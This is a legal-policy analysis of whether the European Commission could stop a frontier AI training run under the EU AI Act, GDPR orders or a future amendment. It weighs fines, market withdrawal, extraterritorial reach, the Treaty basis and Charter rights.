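Even a fine larger than the cost of a training run would not necessarily stop it, because a company in the middle of a run has already spent much of the money and cannot recover it by stopping. The threat of a fine gives the company a financial reason to stop only if the expected fine exceeds the value of finishing. If OpenAI saw a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be about $78 million, little more than a day's revenue at the nearly $2 billion a month it was earning by the end of 2025. One in five may be too high, since Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* predicts that the authorities will prefer collaboration to rigid enforcement at first.

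#### A ceiling based on last year's turnover

The maximum fine also lags behind the revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). At about $90 million a day, the company took in the equivalent of its maximum fine in roughly a day and a half.

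Article 101 does not say what the "preceding" financial year must precede. In competition law it is normally the year before the fining decision, as the Court confirmed in *Britannia Alloys* (2007), and the Commission would probably use the same rule here. A decision in December 2026 would then use Anthropic's turnover for 2025, but one in January 2027 would use its turnover for 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter and had revenue of 1.72 times that amount, or about $17 billion. Its revenue for the first nine months was therefore about $33 billion, and the maximum fine from January would be at least $1 billion, more than seven times the current maximum.

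The Commission has five years to impose a fine, so it could wait until the maximum fine is higher. Waiting would make the fine a better deterrent against the next breach, but it would not interrupt a six-week training run.

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up might raise a billion euros from investors, sell one small model in Europe and spend the rest on a frontier run. Its maximum fine would be 1.5% of the money it had raised.

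#### Daily penalties

A penalty that grew every day would be better suited to stopping a training run than a single fine, because the company could limit what it owed by stopping. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" where it explains how to set the amount, and the implementing regulation uses the same term in its rules on time limits, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose such payments on model providers. The term appears to be left over from another draft or another law. The Court requires a clear legal basis for a penalty, so the Commission could hardly rely on these mentions.

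The Omnibus created daily penalties only for AI systems. If their 5% rate also applied to models, OpenAI would owe up to $1.8 million a day on its 2025 turnover, compared with the about $29 million a day it was paying Microsoft for research and development.

The Commission could try to get a similar effect by making one request after another and fining each refusal. Each fine would need its own preliminary findings and 21-day reply period, and a court would consider whether the total was proportionate to what the company had done.

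### Could the Commission restrict one model to stop another?

Losing the European market could cost more than a fine. Suppose the company with €36.5 billion in annual turnover earns a fifth of it in the Union, or €20 million a day. Its maximum fine of about €1.1 billion equals 55 days of European sales.

Suppose a company sells a model that has passed every safety test, and the company is on day 25 of pre-training a successor that worries the Commission. The Commission cannot order the company to stop the run, so it withdraws the current model from the market and promises to allow the model back once training stops.

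#### Proportionality

A court would first ask what the withdrawal was for. If it was meant to reduce the risk from the current model, the Commission has found no risk that would make it necessary. If it was meant to reduce the risk from the successor, it would work only if the company gave in and stopped the training run. Withdrawal would also take the current model away from hospitals, banks and software companies that rely on it and have nothing to do with the training run. The Commission could avoid this by blocking the successor's launch instead.

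The wording of Article 93 also weakens the Commission's case. The article lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall "the model", which most naturally means the model that raises the concern.

Withdrawing a model from the EU market might even speed up training, because the developer could use some of the chips that had served European customers to train its next model.

#### Misuse of powers

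EU law also forbids an institution from using a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. The EU courts can annul a decision for such a misuse of powers under Article 263 of the Treaty. In *Fedesa* (1990), which concerned a ban on hormones in livestock, the Court required objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the institution had acted exclusively or mainly for another purpose, or to evade a procedure that the Treaty prescribes.

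Applicants rarely prove that an institution misused its powers. Giuffrida, an official who had lost a recruitment competition at the Council of the European Union, did so in *Giuffrida* (1976). The Court annulled the result because the Council had held the competition only to appoint a particular colleague.

In the example, the company would have good evidence of misuse, because the Commission made the model's return depend on ending an unrelated training run. The Commission would almost certainly lose. If it hid its motive and gave a safety reason instead, misuse would be harder to prove. Under the implementing regulation, a company facing a fine cannot see the Commission's internal documents, where a hidden motive would most likely appear. But the safety reason would still have to justify the withdrawal by itself.

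A restriction with a sound, separate reason remains lawful even if officials hope it will slow the successor model, because the test is its main purpose. For example, if the current model helps criminals break into hospital networks, the Commission can restrict it until the company fixes the problem. The company might move engineers from the successor to the repair, which might set back the training run. The Commission could not count on this, since a large company might have enough staff for both.

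### Would blocking the next launch be enough?

The Commission could more easily defend a warning that it will block the successor's launch unless the company deals with the danger, because Article 93 is meant to keep dangerous models off the market. The company would also find it hard to challenge the warning in court, because the Court held in *IBM* (1981) that companies cannot sue over a merely preparatory step.

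It is much less clear that the warning would stop the run. On day 25, the remaining 17 days of computing would cost about €16 million at €2 per chip-hour. If the Union accounts for a fifth of the successor's expected value, the company would keep the other four fifths after a block. The company would abandon the run only if the model's worldwide value, before other costs, were below about €20 million, which is implausible for a company of this size.

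Stopping the run may not even save the €16 million, because the developer may have to pay for the chips even if they stand idle. Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade, and Dina reports that Anthropic either cannot cancel about 80% of this or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity.

It is easier to get a company to pause a training run than to abandon it, but a pause is still expensive because it delays the launch everywhere. Suppose the successor would add €10 million a day to the company's worldwide revenue, including €2 million in Europe. A 30-day pause would cost €300 million in delayed revenue and €29 million in idle chips. A European block would cost €2 million a day, so it would have to last more than five months to cost as much as the pause. The company would therefore pause only if it expected a block longer than that, or if it also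 cared about the danger or its reputation.

The warning is more likely to change how the company trains. Removing some biology data or adding a round of safety training might cost a few million euros and let the company keep selling in Europe. Developers normally build one main model worldwide, so customers elsewhere would get the safer version too.

#### Companies that stay away

A company can also respond by withholding its product from the EU. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. The licence for the first of them, published that September, excluded people and companies based in the EU. Google released its chatbot Bard in 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. These decisions predate the Act's duties for models,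 and data protection law was a major reason for them. In both cases the company finished its product and released it elsewhere first.

A model withheld from the EU market stays outside the Act, even if its developer sells other models there. Another company may still build the withheld model into a product and sell that product in the EU. If the developer has clearly excluded the EU market, the Commission's Guidelines treat the second company as the model's provider. The Commission could then act against that company, which has no control over the training.

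The Commission can put only limited pressure on developers. If it makes entering the European market too costly or uncertain, they may withhold their most capable models, and the Commission would lose its best source of influence over them.

### What if the training takes place abroad?

Most of the large developers that sell models in Europe are American. The Act covers them because of those sales, but it is less clear how far the EU can regulate what they do in the United States.

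#### The effects test

EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad that will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. The Court of Justice confirmed this test in *Intel* (2017). The Commission had fined the chipmaker €1.06 billion, partly over agreements with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Intel objected that these agreements concerned chips it delivered in China. The Court held that probable effects were enough and that the Commission could consider Intel's conduct as a whole. The agreements were part of a strategy to keep Lenovo laptops with a rival's chips off the market, including in Europe.

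The effects test in *Intel* only determines whether the Union may apply a rule to conduct abroad, so there must first be a rule that covers the conduct. The competition rules cover conduct whose object or effect is to restrict competition within the internal market, so effects are part of the rule itself. Article 2 of the AI Act instead depends on placing a model on the market, and even its provision on output used in the Union concerns only systems. *Intel* therefore cannot bring a training run under the Act, even if training a dangerous model in Texas has foreseeable effects in Europe and the developer plans to sell it there.

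The effects would also have to be immediate. A model that escapes during training could damage European networks within hours, but a model that is dangerous only when customers use it has no effect until its developer decides to release it. Under a law that covered training, the Commission could reasonably respond that training and release are parts of one plan, as Intel's agreements were.

#### Conditions for entering the market

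The Union can still make access to its market depend on what a company did elsewhere. In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), American airlines challenged a law that required them to surrender emission allowances for flights to and from Europe, including the parts flown outside Europe. The Court upheld the law because the Union may set conditions for commercial activity on its territory. Similarly, the Act can require a developer that enters the European market to show how it trained and tested a model in Texas.

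A company can refuse such a condition and stay out of the EU market, and the Union may be unable to enforce its rule even after winning in court. After the airline judgment, Congress passed a law that let the US government forbid American airlines to comply. The Union suspended the rule for most intercontinental flights.

#### Collecting the fine

A state may make some rules for conduct abroad, but it cannot send officials to enforce them there without the other state's consent. The Commission therefore cannot seize chips in Texas or have the local police close a data centre. It can address a decision to the developer and, with the help of national courts, collect a fine from the developer's property in the Union, but American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines.

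Google and Microsoft have offices, data centres and many customers in Europe, so they could hardly avoid paying a fine. A smaller developer that serves European customers from American servers may have little in Europe for the Commission to seize. The Commission could still ask it to withdraw its model, but if the developer refused, the Commission would need help from companies with a presence in the Union. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies might well remove a model at the Commission's request, but Article 93 would not require them to, because it is addressed to the model's provider.

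## Does other EU law allow a training halt, and could the AI Act be amended to add one?

The Commission has to rely on the general phrase "mitigation measures" to halt a training run under Article 93. Other provisions of EU law expressly let authorities stop some tests of unfinished AI systems and the use of personal data to train a model, even before anything has been sold. Neither power lets an authority stop a run because the model is becoming dangerous, so a power to do that would need new legislation.

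### Powers to stop tests of AI systems

The AI Act itself contains two such powers, both over AI systems. One applies in regulatory sandboxes, programmes in which a company develops, trains and tests a system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before release. Article 57(11), reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, requires adequate mitigation of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that emerges during development and testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the testing or the company's participation.

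Companies join a sandbox voluntarily. They get advice and, if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, protection from fines. A suspended company loses these benefits but can continue training on its own computers.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office run its own sandbox for the AI systems it supervises. The AI Office takes the national authority's place in that sandbox, so it can suspend tests there. If a developer brought an unreleased research agent into the sandbox, the AI Office could stop the agent's tests, but the developer could keep training the underlying model elsewhere.

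The other power concerns real-world tests of unfinished high-risk systems, for example on job applicants. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 76*, an authority can suspend or end such a test on its territory, or require changes to it, after a serious incident or if the company does not meet the conditions for testing. The authority must give its reasons and explain how the company can challenge the decision. A German order would not stop the same test in Spain, although the German authority would have to explain its decision to its Spanish counterpart.

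#### Was the silence about model training deliberate?

The legislature gave authorities an express power to suspend system tests and gave the Commission no such power over model training. A court could infer that it did not want the Commission to have one, and the wording supports this inference in three ways:

- The rules on real-world testing cover "prospective providers" as well as providers. The drafters therefore had a term for companies that have not released anything, but Article 93 mentions only providers.
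- The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act would have suspended "the development and testing process" in a sandbox if mitigation failed. The enacted text refers only to the testing process.
- Article 57(11) treats suspension as the step to take when mitigation is impossible. That counts against reading "mitigation measures" in Article 93 to include a pause. A short pause to install a safeguard could still qualify, because it is part of the mitigation, but an open-ended one would be harder to defend.

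The Omnibus adds to this evidence because the legislature amended the rules on sandboxes and real-world testing in July 2026 but left Articles 2(8) and 93 unchanged. Under Recital 12, the new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The ban applies only once someone places such a system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.

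The silence may still have been accidental, because the sandbox rules date from the 2021 proposal and negotiators may never have compared them with the rules on general-purpose models, which they added in 2023. Companies also agree to supervision when they enter a sandbox, so the power to suspend their tests is weak evidence about companies that haven't agreed to it. Recital 12 concerns a capability with many lawful uses, and the same legislators might take a different view of a model that could escape during training. On balance, the inference is moderately strong, and it reinforces the exclusion in Article 2(8), which is the bigger obstacle.

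### Banning the use of personal data

The GDPR applies as soon as a company collects or trains on personal data, with no exclusion for development before release. Its Article 58(2)(f) lets a data protection authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Italian authority used this power against ChatGPT in 2023. A company that defies such an order risks a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

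Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead supervisor of Meta and X, which have their European headquarters in Dublin. It has interrupted training on Europeans' data several times without needing a formal ban.

#### Meta and X

Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe. Meta paused the plan in June after the DPC raised concerns. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*, the DPC welcomed the pause on 14 June, twelve days before the deadline for users to opt out.

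The pause lasted eleven months. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, issued an opinion on AI models at the request of the Data Protection Commission (DPC). Meta then revised its plan. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes, including a longer notice period, a simpler objection form and filtering of the data. Training was due to start on 27 May 2025. In *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, Barczentewicz took the statement to mean that the DPC had no objection, but reported that the Hamburg authority had sent Meta a hearing letter, a step that can precede an order. On 23 May a court in Cologne refused to block the training, and it went ahead.

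X began processing its users' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on 7 May 2024. In August, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, using for the first time a national law that lets the court suspend, restrict or prohibit data processing. X agreed on 8 August to stop using the posts it had processed up to 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). The Data Protection Commission (2024) announced in September that X had made this commitment permanent. The DPC's action came partly too late, because the judge understood from X's letter that the company was already training Grok on the data.

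#### AI agents in 2026

The dispute has since moved to data that AI agents collect. In November 2026, X suspended training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a POLITICO story.

On 4 December the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had committed not to train models on private messages that their agents or similar tools extract from users' accounts. The companies had planned to do this, and the people who wrote to those users would probably never have known. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR and will take further action if necessary (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026).

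These companies gave way partly because the DPC could have imposed a ban or asked a court to stop them. The AI Office can hold similar talks with a developer about a dangerous training run, but if the talks fail, it cannot issue a comparable order.

#### Why a data ban does not limit what a model can do

None of these interventions stopped the companies from building stronger models. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, while its plan to train on European posts was still on hold. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, five months after X made its promise permanent.

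The 42-day run in the earlier example uses 15 trillion tokens of training data. Suppose 2% of them, or 300 billion, come from Europeans' social media posts. If the company removed those posts without replacing them, the run would end about 20 hours early. The model would be hardly any worse at designing pathogens, because it would learn that skill mostly from scientific papers and laboratory protocols.

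If an authority issued a wider order banning the use of all European personal data in a run, the developer might have to stop until it had built a new dataset. Text from the web is full of names and other personal details, and a developer cannot easily separate those of Europeans from the rest. According to the European Data Protection Board's opinion, if a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority might order it to delete the dataset or even the model, provided that this is proportionate.

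But the authority would have to show that the company had broken data protection law, not just that the model was dangerous. An authority that used a privacy order to stop a biological risk would invite a claim that it had misused its powers. The Board's opinion also accepts that developers may be able to rely on a "legitimate interest" in training on personal data, and a company with a lawful dataset could build an equally dangerous model.

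Data protection orders also work best before training starts. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) explains that developers cannot currently remove the influence of training data from a model, so a user's later objection affects only future training.

### What would an amendment have to change?

A power to halt the training of new models would require changes to several articles of the AI Act:

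| Article | Current rule | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1(2)(e) and 2(1)(a) | The model rules apply to placing on the market | Cover large training runs as well |
| 2(8) | Excludes development before release | Add an exception for the new power |
| 3(3) and 3(63) | A provider is a company that has released a model, and some models in development do not count | Cover prospective providers and models in training |
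| 92 | Does not mention unreleased models | Allow the Commission to test checkpoints |
| 93 | Lists mitigation and market measures | Add the suspension of training, with conditions and a time limit |
| 101 | Provides fines but no power to impose daily penalties | Add daily penalties for continuing a suspended run |

The exception to Article 2(8) and the new measure in Article 93 matter most. Without the exception, a developer would argue that the new measure applies only to models already on the market.

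Drafters could copy some text from the Omnibus, whose rules for AI systems provide for daily penalties and for fines when a company breaks a binding commitment.

An amendment could also follow the rules on real-world testing. According to the European Commission, a company must submit its test plan to an authority, and the plan counts as approved if the authority has not replied within 30 days. If a developer had to submit its plan for a large training run in the same way, the AI Office could object before the run began, without having to collect evidence, hear the company and write a decision within 42 days. But it would know less at that stage because there would be no checkpoint to test, so it would still need a power to intervene later.

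#### Why the Commission cannot add the power by itself

The Commission's Guidelines only interpret the Act. Even if the Commission wrote in them that it may halt the training of unreleased models, a court would still apply Article 2(8).

Delegated acts are binding, and the Commission adopts them itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Delegated and implementing acts can amend the AI Act, as the Commission's website states, but only the parts that the legislature has opened to such changes. Article 97 lists the provisions that allow delegated acts. For general-purpose models, these provisions cover the thresholds and benchmarks for systemic risk, the criteria for designating a model, and the details of the documentation. The Commission could therefore lower the compute threshold to receive more notifications, or require fuller records of training, but it could not change Article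 2, 3 or 93.

If the legislature added a training halt to that list, it could not leave the rest to the Commission. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) reserves the essential elements of a law for the legislature. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), which concerned border patrols at sea, the Court held that rules giving officials coercive powers that seriously affect fundamental rights involve political choices that the legislature must make. A power to stop a company's main project would probably count as essential too.

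Until July 2026 the Commission could also approve a code of practice by implementing act and give it general validity in the Union. The Omnibus removed that power, on the ground that codes have limited legal effect. Signatories to the Code promise not to develop models with unacceptable risks, and the Commission can no longer use this route to extend that promise to companies that have not signed.

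### How long would an amendment take?

The Act's review clause, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 112* page, requires the Commission to evaluate by 2 August 2028 whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and whether to upgrade its enforcement competences and increase its resources. The Commission must also review the whole Act by 2 August 2029. It must propose amendments whenever they are necessary, even before those dates, taking particular account of developments in technology.

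The Omnibus amended the Act 250 days after it was proposed, enough time for almost six consecutive 42-day training runs. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the text on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July. The original Act took more than three years, from April 2021 to August 2024. If the Commission proposed a training halt at the time of the 2028 review, the halt could become law in April 2029 at the speed of the Omnibus, or in late 2031 at the speed of the original Act.

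The slower estimate may be more realistic. The Omnibus mostly delayed and simplified rules, which many companies wanted, and legislators had to finish it before the original rules for high-risk systems took effect on 2 August. A new power over training would face much more opposition and have no such deadline.

But legislators added the ban on systems that generate intimate images to the Commission's proposal within the same eight months, because such apps had spread quickly and were causing obvious harm. A serious accident during a training run might prompt an equally quick response, though the new power would come too late to halt that run.

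### Could the Treaties support such a power?

An amendment would also need a legal basis in the Treaties. The obvious choice is Article 114 TFEU, the Act's internal-market basis and the only basis the Omnibus cites. Safety can be one reason for an internal-market measure, but it can't be the only reason.

The leading case is *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), usually called *Tobacco Advertising*. An EU directive had banned nearly all advertising and sponsorship of tobacco products, and Germany challenged it. The Court accepted that the Union could have banned tobacco advertisements in magazines, because differing national bans could obstruct the trade in magazines between member states. But the directive also banned advertising on posters, in cinemas, and on ashtrays and parasols in cafés, which did not help trade between member states. The Court annulled the whole directive. It held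 that Article 114's predecessor did not give the Union a general power to regulate the internal market. A measure must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or appreciable distortions of competition. It can prevent future obstacles, but only if they are likely. Once a measure meets this test, public health may be a decisive factor in its content.

#### The case for using Article 114

The Union could argue that member states will otherwise adopt different rules on dangerous training. If France required a permit for large training runs and Sweden did not, developers would move their work to Sweden, and companies that rent out computing power would face different conditions in each country. The Union would need evidence that such national laws are likely.

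A second argument is that dangerous training leads to dangerous products on the EU market. Two earlier laws support it:

- The Clinical Trials Regulation of 2014, based partly on Article 114, lets a member state suspend a trial of a medicine that nobody may sell yet.
- The 2001 directive on releasing genetically modified organisms, based on Article 114's predecessor, lets authorities end field experiments that do not involve placing anything on the market.

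Legislative practice does not bind the Court, but it would be awkward to hold that Article 114 can never cover development work. The Court has also accepted that Article 114 can be the legal basis for a power to prohibit particular conduct. In *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), it upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling when financial stability is at risk.

#### Where the argument weakens

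Authorities can also suspend or terminate laboratory work with genetically modified micro-organisms, but the directive governing that work has a different legal basis, the Union's environmental powers. A model that never leaves its developer's servers is more like a micro-organism in a sealed laboratory than a medicine intended for patients.

A halt limited to models intended for the EU market would therefore more likely than not survive a challenge under Article 114. A power over every large run in Europe, including those for purely internal use, would be much more vulnerable, because its effect on trade would be as remote as that of the ashtrays. The Union could instead base such a power on Article 352 TFEU, which fills gaps in its competence, but this requires the Parliament's consent and a unanimous Council, so a single government could block it. Member states remain responsible for national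 security and might stop a run in their own territory on that ground.

### Freedom of science and freedom of business

A training halt would also have to comply with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In Recital 14 of the Omnibus, legislators defend a ban on one type of AI product, intimate-image systems. They acknowledge that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but argue that it is closely tailored and proportionate. They do not discuss freedom of science, probably because companies may still develop the underlying capabilities.

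The recitals of a law on training halts would have to discuss the freedom of scientific research, which Article 13 of the Charter protects, because some large training runs produce scientific knowledge. How far a company can rely on Article 13 when it builds a commercial product is unsettled. The Charter allows limits on this freedom if they are provided for by law, respect its essence and are proportionate. A high compute threshold would help, because it would exempt most academic work. At the prices in the earlier example, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about €11 million in computing time, which is beyond most university projects.

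Freedom to conduct a business is a weaker objection. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the Court held that public authorities may limit this freedom in many ways in the public interest. It upheld a rule that made broadcasters share short extracts of events to which they had exclusive rights and limited their compensation to the cost of providing access.

Proportionality would limit individual halt orders more than the law that allows them. The Court gives legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions and annuls their choices only if they are manifestly inappropriate. It would examine more closely whether the Commission had enough evidence to stop a particular run. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (2002), a case about antibiotics in animal feed, the General Court held that the institutions may act before science has fully proved a risk, but not on a purely hypothetical one. Evidence that a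 checkpoint had helped testers plan the release of a pathogen would probably be enough, while a general belief that the next generation of models will be dangerous probably would not.

A law would be easiest to defend if it required the Commission to try milder measures first and limited each halt to, say, 30 days, renewable only on new evidence. In the earlier example, a 30-day pause cost the company about €329 million, nearly all of it in delayed revenue. That is a heavy burden, but a court could accept it if the alternative were a serious risk of many deaths.

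### Who wants a power to block training?

Calls for a power to halt training go back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the developers refused.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a narrower rule in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down promptly, including during training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. Critics could make the same objection to an EU power that relied on a compute threshold, but it would be less convincing for dangers that arise before anyone uses the model.

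The Commission did not ask for a power over training in its Omnibus proposal. Recent disagreement has been about weaker powers, such as urgent orders to keep a model off the market, which CCIA Europe opposed and Uuk supported.

The most detailed recent proposal from a developer concerns American law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

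David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves, according to the Axios story *AI leaders beg*. The criticism is partly persuasive, since a large developer can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a newcomer can, and a waiting period could make it harder for rivals to catch up. It is less persuasive against the power to block training, because that power would first affect the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic.

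The waiting period would suit the EU's problem well because it would give a regulator 60 to 90 days to examine a finished model before the developer uses it to help build the next one. Under the AI Act, the Commission has at most the length of the training run, which is 42 days in the example, and often much less. An American law would also be easier to enforce against most large developers, because American authorities could enter a data centre in Texas and stop the run.
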